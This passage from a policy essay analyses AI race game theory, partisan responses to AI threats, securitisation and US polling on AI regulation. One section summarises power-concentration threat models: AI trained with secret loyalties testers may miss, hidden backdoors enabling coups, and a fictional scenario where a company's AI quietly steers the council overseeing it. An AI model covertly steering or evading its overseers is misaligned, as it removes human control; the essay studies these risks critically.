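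The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model want profits and have no political enmity, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Of the two strategies in the model, only racing is stable if the danger from outrunning safety research is low, and only restraint is stable if it is high. In between, both are stable, so the same two firms, with the same fears, might race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do.

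Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the effect of rivalry from that of the ordinary tendency to ignore harm to others. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set how much computing power went into research, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4 per cent. Removing the commercial prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders of calculation. The rest arises because each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. The split depends heavily on assumptions. At a lower starting risk of 25 per cent, the prize's share falls to 44 per cent.

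In Gan's model, one laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to all three laboratories. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan therefore doesn't expect it to slow the race.

### A threshold worked by hand

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates how enmity and risk trade off. It considers one competitor whose rival is certain to be safe. The competitor's payoffs, taken from Armstrong and his colleagues, are 1 for winning safely, 1 − e for a rival's safe win and 0 for disaster.

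A careful competitor wins with probability q. If it cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to q′, but if it wins, there is a risk r that its AI causes a disaster. Its expected payoffs are:

- careful: q + (1 − q)(1 − e) = 1 − e(1 − q)
- cutting corners: q′(1 − r) + (1 − q′)(1 − e) = 1 − e(1 − q′) − q′r

Subtracting the first from the second leaves e(q′ − q) − q′r. The first term is what the competitor gains by making defeat less likely, and the second is what it loses by making disaster more likely. Cutting corners pays when the difference is positive, which means when

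e > q′r / (q′ − q).

Suppose cutting corners raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. At r = 0.1, the threshold is 0.08/0.3, or about 0.27, so even mild enmity is enough to make cutting corners worthwhile. At r = 0.3, the threshold is 0.8. At r = 0.4, it is about 1.07, which is above the scale's maximum of 1, so cutting corners is never worthwhile for anyone who thinks disaster is at least as bad as defeat.

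Suppose two advisers to the same competitor, Ann and Ben, both put enmity at 0.5 and value being careful at 0.75. Ann thinks the risk, r, is 0.1, so she values cutting corners at 0.82 and recommends it. Ben thinks r is 0.3, so he values cutting corners at 0.66 and recommends caution. They disagree only about how risky the machine is, though an outsider might conclude that Ann hates the rival more. She would recommend caution if she came to believe that r was above about 0.19, even if she disliked the rival as much as ever.

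Cooperation therefore depends on enmity relative to perceived risk. A campaigner can try to reduce hostility or to persuade people that the danger is real, and either may be enough. Trump's remarks in September 2026 worked against both aims. He called the warnings a hoax, and if they are, the perceived risk r is close to zero and almost any enmity justifies haste. About two weeks later he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Those remarks also make losing sound very bad.

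*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Its example suggests that they wouldn't need to be fanatics to do so. A competitor with enmity at 0.5 would accept a risk of almost 19 per cent, and one with enmity at 1 would accept up to 37.5 per cent.

### When the rival may be careless too

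The assumption of a safe rival is generous. Suppose instead that both sides face the same choice. If both are careful or both cut corners, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one cuts corners, it wins 80 per cent of the time. With enmity still at 0.5, one side's expected payoffs are:

| What the two sides do | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
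| Only this side cuts corners | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Only the rival cuts corners | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Both cut corners | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

At r = 0.1, each side does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. A promise will not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking its word. At r = 0.5, each side is careful whatever the other does, so they hardly need an agreement.

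At r = 0.3, each side wants to match the other. Ben would be careful if he trusted his rival to be careful. Otherwise, he would cut corners to win the race, because the machine might kill him if a careless rival won. Rules and inspections could help most here, since each side would keep an agreement as long as it could see the other keeping it.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a similar pattern in a model of two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, where a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, the outcome depends on how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. With little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe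 victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the two figures, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.

Those figures correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10 on the 2013 scale, because the worse a disaster would be, the smaller the difference between victory and defeat is by comparison. The argument from shared humanity works in the same way, because people who dislike their opponents can still recognize how much worse extinction would be than losing to them.

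A shared danger may not always deter rivals from racing, even when the potential disaster is very large. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors who regard second place as infinitely bad have reason to remove their safeguards, however severe the disaster would be.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue instead that racers overestimate what they stand to win and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the example, the increase from 0.5 to 0.8 would last only until the rival noticed.

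People may not calculate this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. An unsafe move took a player one and a half steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Increasing the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people played unsafe. They were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had, and players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. The researchers explored these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested in a new experiment. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, and people might be more cautious about a danger that everyone shared. Still, seeing a rival slow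 down may influence people more than risk statistics alone.

None of these models directly describes Democrats and Republicans, because the parties don't run competing laboratories. They compete for control of a government that can regulate AI companies, buy from them or, in an emergency, take them over. Roussel and colleagues note that their model leaves out this kind of competition, which may lead a ruling party to put the next election ahead of its country's long-term interest. Enmity also differs from affective polarisation. A voter can despise the other party's supporters and still much prefer that party's rule to extinction. Another may get on well with them but dread what their leader would do with a superintelligence.

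### If the machine obeys

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe an extreme case of what people fear, which could happen without the AI malfunctioning. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Most rulers have depended on other people's cooperation. Generals can refuse orders, officials can resign and workers can strike. Stead and Hobbs think loyal AI systems could free a head of state or a company's leaders from the coalition that now restrains them. In *Extreme power concentration*, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed 130,000 people at its peak. A group with a large AI workforce could attempt something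 comparable without persuading so many people that it was acceptable.

The profile describes several ways to seize a government. Engineers might train military AI to obey a particular official rather than the law. They might give systems a secret loyalty, which later systems could inherit and testers might not detect. A company or country with much better hackers could take over another's military AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", which might need only one engineer with a hidden way into the system. It also quotes Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote in 2025 that, in the extreme, a single person could have millions of superintelligent systems helping them seize power.

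There are reasons to doubt these scenarios. 80,000 Hours points out that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that commercial competition might keep powerful AI widely available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated influence alone doesn't establish a catastrophe. Someone also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

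AI developers' own policies forbid some of this. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much language models help users who want to shift power, cites Anthropic's ban on assisting illegitimate concentrations of power and an OpenAI rule against eroding civic participation. Such rules may stop an ordinary customer, but they protect less well against the people who write them or a government that can order a company to change them.

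The fear of concentrated power also complicates the remedies for racing. Armstrong and his colleagues recommend that teams merge, because fewer teams usually means less risk. But a single merged project would leave one group in control, and anyone outside it would have more to fear. Gan finds that if laboratories all published their discoveries at once, they would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, since nobody could get ahead. But publishing would spread dangerous abilities widely, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* questions whether anyone could monitor and govern them.

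### Who would hold the power to say no

Someone would have to enforce a ban on superintelligence, and an agency that could inspect every data centre and halt every private project would itself be powerful. Beall, who describes himself as on the libertarian side, says that nationalisation may become necessary if AGI threatens the constitutional order. A voter who distrusts the president might see nationalisation itself as the threat. Fudenberg and Koh note that other critics fear government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

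80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which both fears come true. To stay ahead of China, the American government places all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Within a few years, the company's systems are quietly steering the decisions of the council that was supposed to oversee it. People who agree completely about runaway AI could still disagree about whether to create such a council.

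The same distrust can also bring people into a coalition. 80,000 Hours argues that preventing extreme concentration of power is in almost everyone's interest, including most of the powerful, who might lose out to their rivals. Someone who thinks engineers will keep AI under control may still oppose anyone building a superintelligence, because the other side might end up owning it.

The hostility that drives competitors to race can also make a rule that binds both of them more attractive. Suppose, in another invented example, that two parties are equally likely to control a perfectly safe superintelligence. Each values controlling it at 1 and the other party controlling it at 0.2, which is an enmity of 0.8. The prospect is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 to each. If they value a world without superintelligence at 0.7, both prefer a ban, even though neither thinks the machine would ever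 escape. With enmity at only 0.2, the prospect is worth 0.9 and neither wants a ban.

But a party that gave itself an 80 per cent chance of being in control would value the prospect at 0.84, even with enmity at 0.8, and would refuse the ban. Such a bargain is easiest while neither side knows who will be in power when the technology arrives. It must also bind both sides equally. A party that expects its opponent to control the enforcement agency will also expect to be the only one that has to obey.

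## Whether a common threat unites political opponents

According to premise 3, people who see a common threat set their smaller differences aside. Democrats and Republicans could do that by coming to like each other more, agreeing that the danger is real, or backing the same measures against it. A law needs only enough people to back the same measures, but most of the psychological research is about whether rivals come to like each other.

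### A wider "we"

The usual explanation of how a threat could unite people is the *common ingroup identity model*, which the psychologist Samuel Gaertner and colleagues set out in 1993. People favour their own group even when the group means nothing. When experimenters divide strangers by tossing a coin, the strangers give more money to people on their own side. But everyone belongs to several groups, some inside others, such as a family, a town, a party, a country and a species. In the model, hostility falls when people start to think of a larger group that includes both sides. A common enemy is one way to prompt this shift, and a national holiday might be another.

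Much of the background comes from a study that Muzafer Sherif ran in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. His staff split 22 boys, aged about eleven, into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins, and shared meals didn't ease the hostility. They became friendlier when the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failed water supply and a truck that wouldn't start.

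Sherif's boys faced common problems rather than a common enemy. At an earlier camp, he had united rival groups against a team from outside, but he disliked the method because it only moved the conflict to a larger scale.

The psychologist and writer Gina Perry later went through Sherif's papers and interviewed some of the boys. She found that at a similar camp in 1953, the boys had made friends before the staff divided them. When the staff tried to provoke a fight, the boys blamed the staff, and Sherif abandoned the study. In 1954 he kept the groups apart from the start. If Perry is right that adults stoked much of the hostility, Robbers Cave is better evidence that leaders can turn groups against each other than that groups become hostile on their own.

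### Robots as the outsiders

*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) applied the model to machines. Christians and Muslims hold different beliefs, but both are human, and that may be easier to notice when they are compared with robots. The researchers predicted that thinking about robot workers would increase people's sense of closeness to all other humans, which they call *panhumanism*, and so reduce prejudice. They tested this in six studies with 3,312 participants.

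In the first study, 181 people rated how anxious they felt about robots and about several human groups. Those who worried more about robots tended to be less prejudiced. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from each of their answers before running the regressions. If someone's score for robots is above their average, some of their other scores must be below it, so the subtraction alone can produce a negative link.

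In Study 2, an experiment, some participants read an article called "Robots: Here to Stay?", about machines taking human jobs, and others read "Robots: Just a Fad?", which said that robots would never be able to do most human jobs. Among the 323 people who passed the attention checks, readers of the first article were less anxious about immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations, and more willing to have them as neighbours. The difference in resentment of immigrants could easily have been due to chance.

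The effects were about d = 0.2, meaning the two groups' averages were a fifth of a standard deviation apart. In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the reader of "Here to Stay?" would be the more tolerant about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the articles made no difference.

Study 2 had no neutral control group. Everyone read about robots, so the first article may have made people more tolerant, or the second may have made them less tolerant. In Study 3, 599 people rated how they would feel about members of the same human groups as a child's spouse, a boss, a politician, a doctor or a military commander. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for each role, while the others saw no mention of robots. Those who also rated the robot rated the human groups nearly 8 points higher on a 100-point scale. This comparison has a proper baseline,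 but people may have rated the human groups higher simply because they were comparing them with a robot, without feeling any closer to humanity.

Study 4 measured how participants behaved in an imaginary setting. They shared out bonuses averaging about $100 among members of a future community. When all the members were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less on average than white workers. When some were robots, the gap was $1.29, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between Asian and white workers also shrank, but that change may have been due to chance.

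The last two studies measured panhumanism directly. In Study 5, people wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce, a time they had felt very anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted twelve human groups into two boxes, one of which also contained themselves. Those who wrote about robots put about one more group in their own box than the others did, but they were no less prejudiced overall. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the sorting task distracted people. In Study 6, with 607 participants, reading about robots increased both panhumanism and tolerance. But the robot text included a prompt to consider how one might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which comes close to suggesting the answer.

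Pooling the studies gives an effect of about d = 0.26, similar across political groups. This is reasonable evidence that robots can make people slightly more tolerant for a few minutes. But the studies measured prejudice over race, religion, sexual orientation and immigration, not hostility between Democrats and Republicans. The closest measure was the sorting task, which included left-wing and right-wing extremists among its groups.

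The result may not carry over to political parties. Many people are ashamed of racial prejudice but regard their dislike of the other party as a fair response to what it believes and does. Unlike an immigrant neighbour, the other party also competes to decide what the government will do about robots.

### When people blame each other for the machines

However, Jackson and colleagues also found that, among 37 countries, those that had automated fastest over 42 years had become more prejudiced, partly because unemployment had risen. In a newspaper commentary republished by the University of Alberta, the three researchers compared the effect they hoped for with the film *Independence Day*, in which humanity unites against invading aliens. They also pointed out that politicians often blame immigrants for unemployment caused by automation.

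Workers threatened by automation may turn against immigrants. *Misattributed blame* (2021) found, in a large 2016 American election survey, that people whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to want limits on immigration. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found a similar link across 12 studies with 31,581 participants in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*. Most of their evidence is correlational, but the last study was an experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* Participants who decided whom a company should lay off chose a larger percentage of immigrants when the company was replacing people with technology than when it was restructuring.

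According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three studies in which she gave people evidence that automation threatened jobs far more than immigration or trade did. Their views on immigration and trade stayed the same.

*Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) presents a more direct challenge. In one of its experiments, 400 people saw news pages adapted from Jackson and colleagues' work. Those who saw the more threatening version became less willing to help members of an out-group but no less willing to help their own. The experiment measured helping rather than prejudice, so it isn't an exact replication. Still, if robots made people think of all humans as one group, those people should have become more willing to help the out-group.

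Jackson and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the findings. People who think of robots as a rival group, like a crowd of humanoids in a factory, may feel closer to other humans. Those who think of automation as an economic change, like self-checkout tills, may see other people as competitors for the remaining jobs. Nobody has properly tested this explanation. If it is right, campaigners who warn about both a machine takeover and lost jobs may be uniting their audience with the first warning and dividing it with the second.

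Some evidence suggests that AI can serve as the rival group. Wang and Peng (2023) found in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* that people with more experience of AI identified more with humanity as a whole. The link remained after they controlled for education, age and experience abroad. Most of their participants were Chinese, and the data can't show that experience of AI caused the stronger identification. People who already think of themselves as citizens of the world may be keener on new technology.

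The most useful test of premise 3 would frighten some partisans about AI and then measure how they feel about the other party. Recent studies come close to this but don't do it. Jiaqian Wang's *Defending Human Identity* (2026) treats AI as a threat to human identity, but its ten studies measure aversion to AI. Siyu Wang's registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (2026), asks Americans to reflect on their economic or cultural identity, then measures donations and support for policies. Other experiments do measure party dislike, but they use AI as a conversation partner. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to chatbots posing as partisans, and polarisation fell when the bot defied expectations, for instance by belonging to the other party but agreeing with the participant. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces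 Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) also studies contact with AI, not fear of it.

### Foreign enemies and American parties

The best evidence about party feeling therefore comes from other threats, mostly foreign governments. Many political scientists have blamed the growth of American polarisation on the loss of the Soviet Union as a common enemy. The timing fits, but in roughly the same period southern states were moving to the Republicans and Congress was changing its rules. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick, 2021) looked for evidence that didn't depend on comparing whole eras.

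She began with speeches in Congress about countries that had at some point triggered a security crisis for the United States. She measured partisanship by how accurately a computer program could identify a speaker's party from the words. If crises united politicians, the program should have been less accurate during them. Before 1940 it was, though that result depends on a handful of crises. After 1940, speech about crises has followed the general trend in American politics, growing steadily more partisan since the 1970s.

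Myrick used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president. The gap narrowed slightly during crises. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, half of that effect had disappeared and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap widened more in election years than it narrowed during crises. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had a larger effect, but within two years the approval gap and the partisanship of speeches about foreign adversaries had both reached record highs.

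In June 2019, Myrick ran an experiment with 2,500 American adults. A fifth read nothing. The others read a short report, based on real intelligence assessments, about China's military build-up, spying and ability to attack power grids. Myrick told half of these readers that the report came from nonpartisan experts and the other half that it came from the Trump administration.

When the report came from experts, the gap between Republicans and Democrats over whether China was a threat was about a third as large as among people who had read nothing. When the same report came from Trump, the gap was twice as large as in that group, because Republicans became more alarmed and Democrats didn't. Trump's version also roughly doubled the gap over whether using military force against China was acceptable. The experts' version didn't narrow that gap, so people can agree about a danger without agreeing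 on what to do about it.

Reading about China did not make the parties like each other noticeably more. Participants who had read nothing rated their own party about 53 points above the other on a 100-point scale. Among those who read about China, the gap was one to three points smaller, which could have been chance. Adding a passage about a coming ideological battle over democracy and human rights made no difference.

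Two political scientists ran a similar experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, adding a version in which the Biden administration gave the warning. This time it hardly mattered who gave it. All three versions raised support in both parties for tougher policies on China, such as more military spending and less trade. On most policies, support rose by similar amounts in both parties, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Four measures of party dislike didn't fall either.

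The difference probably arose because Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about China by then, so Democrats no longer took a warning from Trump as a sign that China was a Republican concern. If so, a partisan messenger does the most damage while the parties are still forming their views, as they were on superintelligence when Trump called the warnings a hoax.

Parallel movement can produce a majority even though it leaves the gap between parties unchanged. In an invented example with two parties of equal size, 55 per cent of one and 35 per cent of the other want the government to license the most powerful AI systems, which is 45 per cent of all partisans. If a warning adds 10 points in each party, a generous allowance for one message, overall support rises to 55 per cent. The gap is still 20 points, and people dislike each other as much as before. Politicians in the second party who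 backed licensing would still be going against a majority of their own voters. But the argument from shared humanity only requires opponents to back the same law, not to like each other.

### Agreement first, or unity first?

In *Us And Them*, Schwartz and Tierney (2025) tested whether a more dramatic threat would reduce polarisation. A vivid account of the danger from China didn't reduce it by itself, but did when combined with news that policymakers agreed about the threat.

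This is the most encouraging result for premise 3, but in this experiment a common danger united opponents only after their leaders had come together. The argument depends on the opposite order, in which the danger brings opponents together, as campaigners hope it will. Public agreement between people like Sanders and Bannon could therefore matter even if they want different laws.

Along with this unity, participants became more willing to break norms on the use of force against China. *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility*, a summary of research by Nicholas Sambanis and Amber Hye-Yon Lee (2025), suggests a possible reason. In their American experiments, an external threat made people identify more strongly with the nation, but mainly through hostility to foreigners rather than greater affection for fellow citizens. The threat also didn't generally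 weaken people's attachment to their party, as long as they saw no conflict between party and country. Most partisans probably see none, since they think their own party is the one that stands up for the country.

A common enemy can even divide political opponents further. In *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) had 1,670 Republicans and Democrats read about a plot by Russia, Iran and China, about Fourth of July celebrations, or about ancient drawings. Each participant then estimated what percentage of recent immigrants were college educated, saw an estimate supposedly from a member of the other party, and could revise the first guess. Participants earned more money for accurate answers. The other estimate actually came from a program that always gave a figure about 50 points from the participant's first guess.

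Republicans who had read about the foreign plot moved less towards the "Democrat" than those who had read about the drawings. Democrats behaved much the same in every group. Partway through the study, American forces killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani, and Republicans who took part after that were less influenced by Democrats than those who took part before.

Jahani and colleagues think people can disagree about who belongs to the larger group. Republicans who had read about the plot felt more American but no closer to Democrats. When the country is in danger, someone who regards the other party as un-American may become more suspicious that it is helping the enemy.

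Appealing to shared humanity has an advantage over appealing to patriotism, because people can more easily dispute that the other party's voters are truly American than that they are human. People might still accuse their opponents of siding with the machines, or with the companies that build them.

All this evidence on parties comes from the United States, a large country far from its main rivals. Myrick suggests that threats may unite people more in small states or states with a hostile neighbour.

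### Why AI is a less obvious enemy

The definition of a crisis that Myrick used requires decision-makers to know that they have limited time to respond. Superintelligence has no agreed date, and the few people who expect a disaster by a particular year disagree about the year. AI improves through a series of product releases, most of which change daily life very little.

Perhaps for this reason, many people find the danger hard to take in. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and the risk of extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children did best. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an attempt to lead audiences from their everyday worries about AI to catastrophic risks and then to regulation. The researchers unexpectedly found that they needed a real example of harm to make catastrophe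 plausible. After they gave one and admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction, participants started to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

People also disagree about the danger itself. In 1962, Americans could all see photographs of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, even if they disagreed about what to do. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so people have to rely on someone else's account of it. Who gives that account matters more than it did in Myrick's experiment, where the report described things China was already doing. Her result suggests using nonpartisan experts, but AI experts disagree with each other, and each party can find some it likes.

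Unlike Soviet missiles, AI is also useful to Americans. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), at least 84 per cent of Republicans, Democrats and independents called AI at least somewhat risky for society, and at least 74 per cent of each group called it at least somewhat beneficial, so more than half of each group thought both. People who find AI both risky and useful may want rules for it, but they are less likely to unite against it as an enemy.

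Finally, much of the technology comes from the United States itself. AI companies employ voters, build data centres in particular towns and give money to politicians, so a threat from AI can help one side while it frightens both. Myrick uses Russian interference in the 2016 election to show how such a threat divides people. Many people thought the interference had helped Trump, and Democrats came to see Russia as a much greater threat than Republicans did.

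According to The National Interest's *Does America Need an Enemy?*, psychologists have found that dangers caused by a responsible agent, such as the Soviet Union, motivate people more than impersonal ones such as global warming. A superintelligence with its own aims would be an agent, while gradually handing economic decisions to software would be more like global warming. Campaigners who describe AI as an invader may therefore unite more people, but they commit themselves to the more disputed account of the danger.

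### The pandemic as a test

Myrick points out that Republicans and Democrats soon differed in how dangerous they thought COVID-19 was, how they behaved and which policies they supported. The virus had seemed likely to unite them because it wasn't tied to either party, everyone could catch it, and the deaths were real and recent. Political scientists had distinguished threats that frighten people without any political message, such as an infectious disease, from threats that politicians have to explain, such as insecure borders. In theory, the first kind should divide people less.

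The case is strong evidence that an obvious danger is not enough to unite political opponents. Parties divided over a disease that was already filling hospitals, so they could certainly divide over an AI system that nobody has built.

Partisan division over COVID-19 did not clearly prevent action. In March 2020, the Senate passed a relief package of about two trillion dollars by 96 votes to 0. The parties found it much harder to agree on masks and closures, which restricted what people could do. For the companies and workers who would lose by it, a limit on AI would be more like the closures than the relief payments. But a rule for a few very large developers would burden ordinary people much less than staying at home did.

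### When survival becomes an excuse

Some critics would worry more if the appeal to a common threat worked, because it could lead to *securitisation*, the process of turning an ordinary political issue into a matter of survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who gave the theory its best-known form in 1998, described securitisation as something people do with words. A speaker declares that something the audience values will be destroyed unless somebody acts at once. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can break rules that normally bind politicians, such as those requiring open debate or respect for civil liberties. This can happen whether or not the threat is real.

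A declaration that humanity faces extinction would be the most powerful of this kind. If the alternative is everyone's death, scientists who doubt the danger, companies that sue the regulator and opposition parties that delay a bill can all look like accomplices. A president could also cite the threat to justify postponing an election or taking over an AI laboratory for private ends. Bannon wants the president to act alone because Congress is slow, which is a mild example of this reasoning.

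The experiments give this worry some support. Schwartz and Tierney's participants became both more united and more willing to break norms. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) reports three experiments in China in which reading about or watching capable robots increased people's preference for strict hierarchies, apparently because it made them feel less in control of their lives. Unity can also hide other problems. According to *The National Interest*, the Cold War consensus of the 1950s looked harmonious while Americans ignored important social problems. Myrick warns that leaders who believe threats unite people may exaggerate threats or even create them.

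Someone who thinks the danger is real can reply that the risk of abuse doesn't make a warning false. If superintelligence might kill everyone, people need to know that to decide what to do, and keeping quiet to protect democracy would take the decision away from them. Dismissing the danger can also shut down debate, as when a president calls it a hoax.

The reply is stronger if it also covers what happens after the warning. Governments already regulate nuclear power stations and passenger aircraft, which can kill many people, through published rules, inspectors and courts, without arresting people who think the rules are too strict. A law on superintelligence could work the same way, with powers that lapse unless the legislature renews them. The Pro-Human AI Declaration sets two conditions for lifting its ban, scientific agreement and public support, and these would mean little unless scientists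 and voters were free to disagree.

A finding in Dolan's report fits this reply. In the third experiment, 458 people watched videos of either capable or clumsy robots and read an essay about society. Watching capable robots increased the preference for hierarchy if the essay described a society without adequate laws for AI, but had no significant effect if it described one with robust laws. The participants were all Chinese, and they rated hierarchies at work, not emergency powers. Even so, the result suggests that passing ordinary regulation early might make people less inclined to want a strongman later.

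Hearings, court review and renewal votes take months or years, and the people most convinced that disaster is near will be the least willing to wait.

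## What voters of different parties agree on about AI

American Democrats and Republicans have similar levels of concern about AI and similar support for many measures to regulate it. There is far less evidence that either party's voters would choose a candidate because of superintelligence, or give anything up to prevent it. A voter can worry about AI and support licensing the most powerful systems, but still choose her senator based on grocery prices and object if licensing makes anything more expensive. Headlines about what voters want often combine these separate attitudes.

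### Equal concern, different worries

From 9 to 15 June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Fifty per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Both figures include independents who lean towards the party. Only about one in ten on each side was more excited than concerned.

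Worry about AI rose among Democrats from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023. Republicans used to be the more worried party, but their figure fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, perhaps because some of them were following their leaders. Because the two parties were moving in opposite directions, their agreement may be temporary, and we can't tell from a single reading whether it will last.

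Pew's question was also about daily life, so a parent who dislikes chatbots doing homework gives the same answer as someone who expects AI to kill everyone. The parties look less alike in surveys about particular worries. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 50 per cent of employed Democrats but 32 per cent of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which the share of adults highly concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41 to 53 per cent in a year. Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

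### Support for rules

The highest figures for both parties come from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger safeguards. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters for its report *The AI Safety Majority*. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) gives the results. A guaranteed "off" switch had the support of 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans. Most also wanted Congress to address loss of control over AI (87 and 82 per cent) and thought companies shouldn't build such systems until they are controllable (84 and 83 per cent). Compulsory safety tests before release had the support of 72 per cent in each party. If about 400 of the voters came from each party, chance alone could produce a gap of around five points, so the differences between the parties are barely distinguishable from zero.

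The parties were further apart in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,330 adult citizens, which ran from 17 February to 20 March 2026. Asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 77 per cent of Democrats, 72 per cent of independents and 53 per cent of Republicans said too little. Partisan loyalty, rather than views on AI, probably explains some of that 24-point gap, since Republicans who gave that answer were criticising a Republican administration. Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43 per cent thought the government had done too little.

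The same survey asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 election to Trump, would have done a better or worse job than he had in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans thought she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, though it seems very large for an issue on which the parties supposedly agree. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

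The gap between the parties was smallest on AI because more people in both parties thought the choice of president would have made no difference. On AI, 22 per cent of each party answered "about the same", compared with 7 per cent of Democrats and 6 per cent of Republicans on immigration. The pollsters suggest that AI is too new for the parties to have settled positions on it. The question also mostly measures loyalty, because it asks people to compare two politicians they already love or hate.

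In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted from 15 to 18 May 2026, 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans said AI regulation should prioritise protecting the public interest over promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The gap between age groups was larger, with 88 per cent of voters aged 65 and over choosing protection, compared with 66 per cent of those under 30. Six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

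| Position | Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| AI should have a guaranteed off switch | Cawley, published June 2026 | 88% | 83% |
| Don't build AI until it is controllable | Cawley, published June 2026 | 84% | 83% |
| Protecting the public comes before innovation | Balara, May 2026 | 83% | 77% |
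| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| Coordinate with other countries on AI | Balara, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% |

Voters of different parties agree most on broad safeguards that no specific person or institution has to provide. They agree less when a question involves the current government or foreign governments.

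### What an 80 per cent majority may be worth

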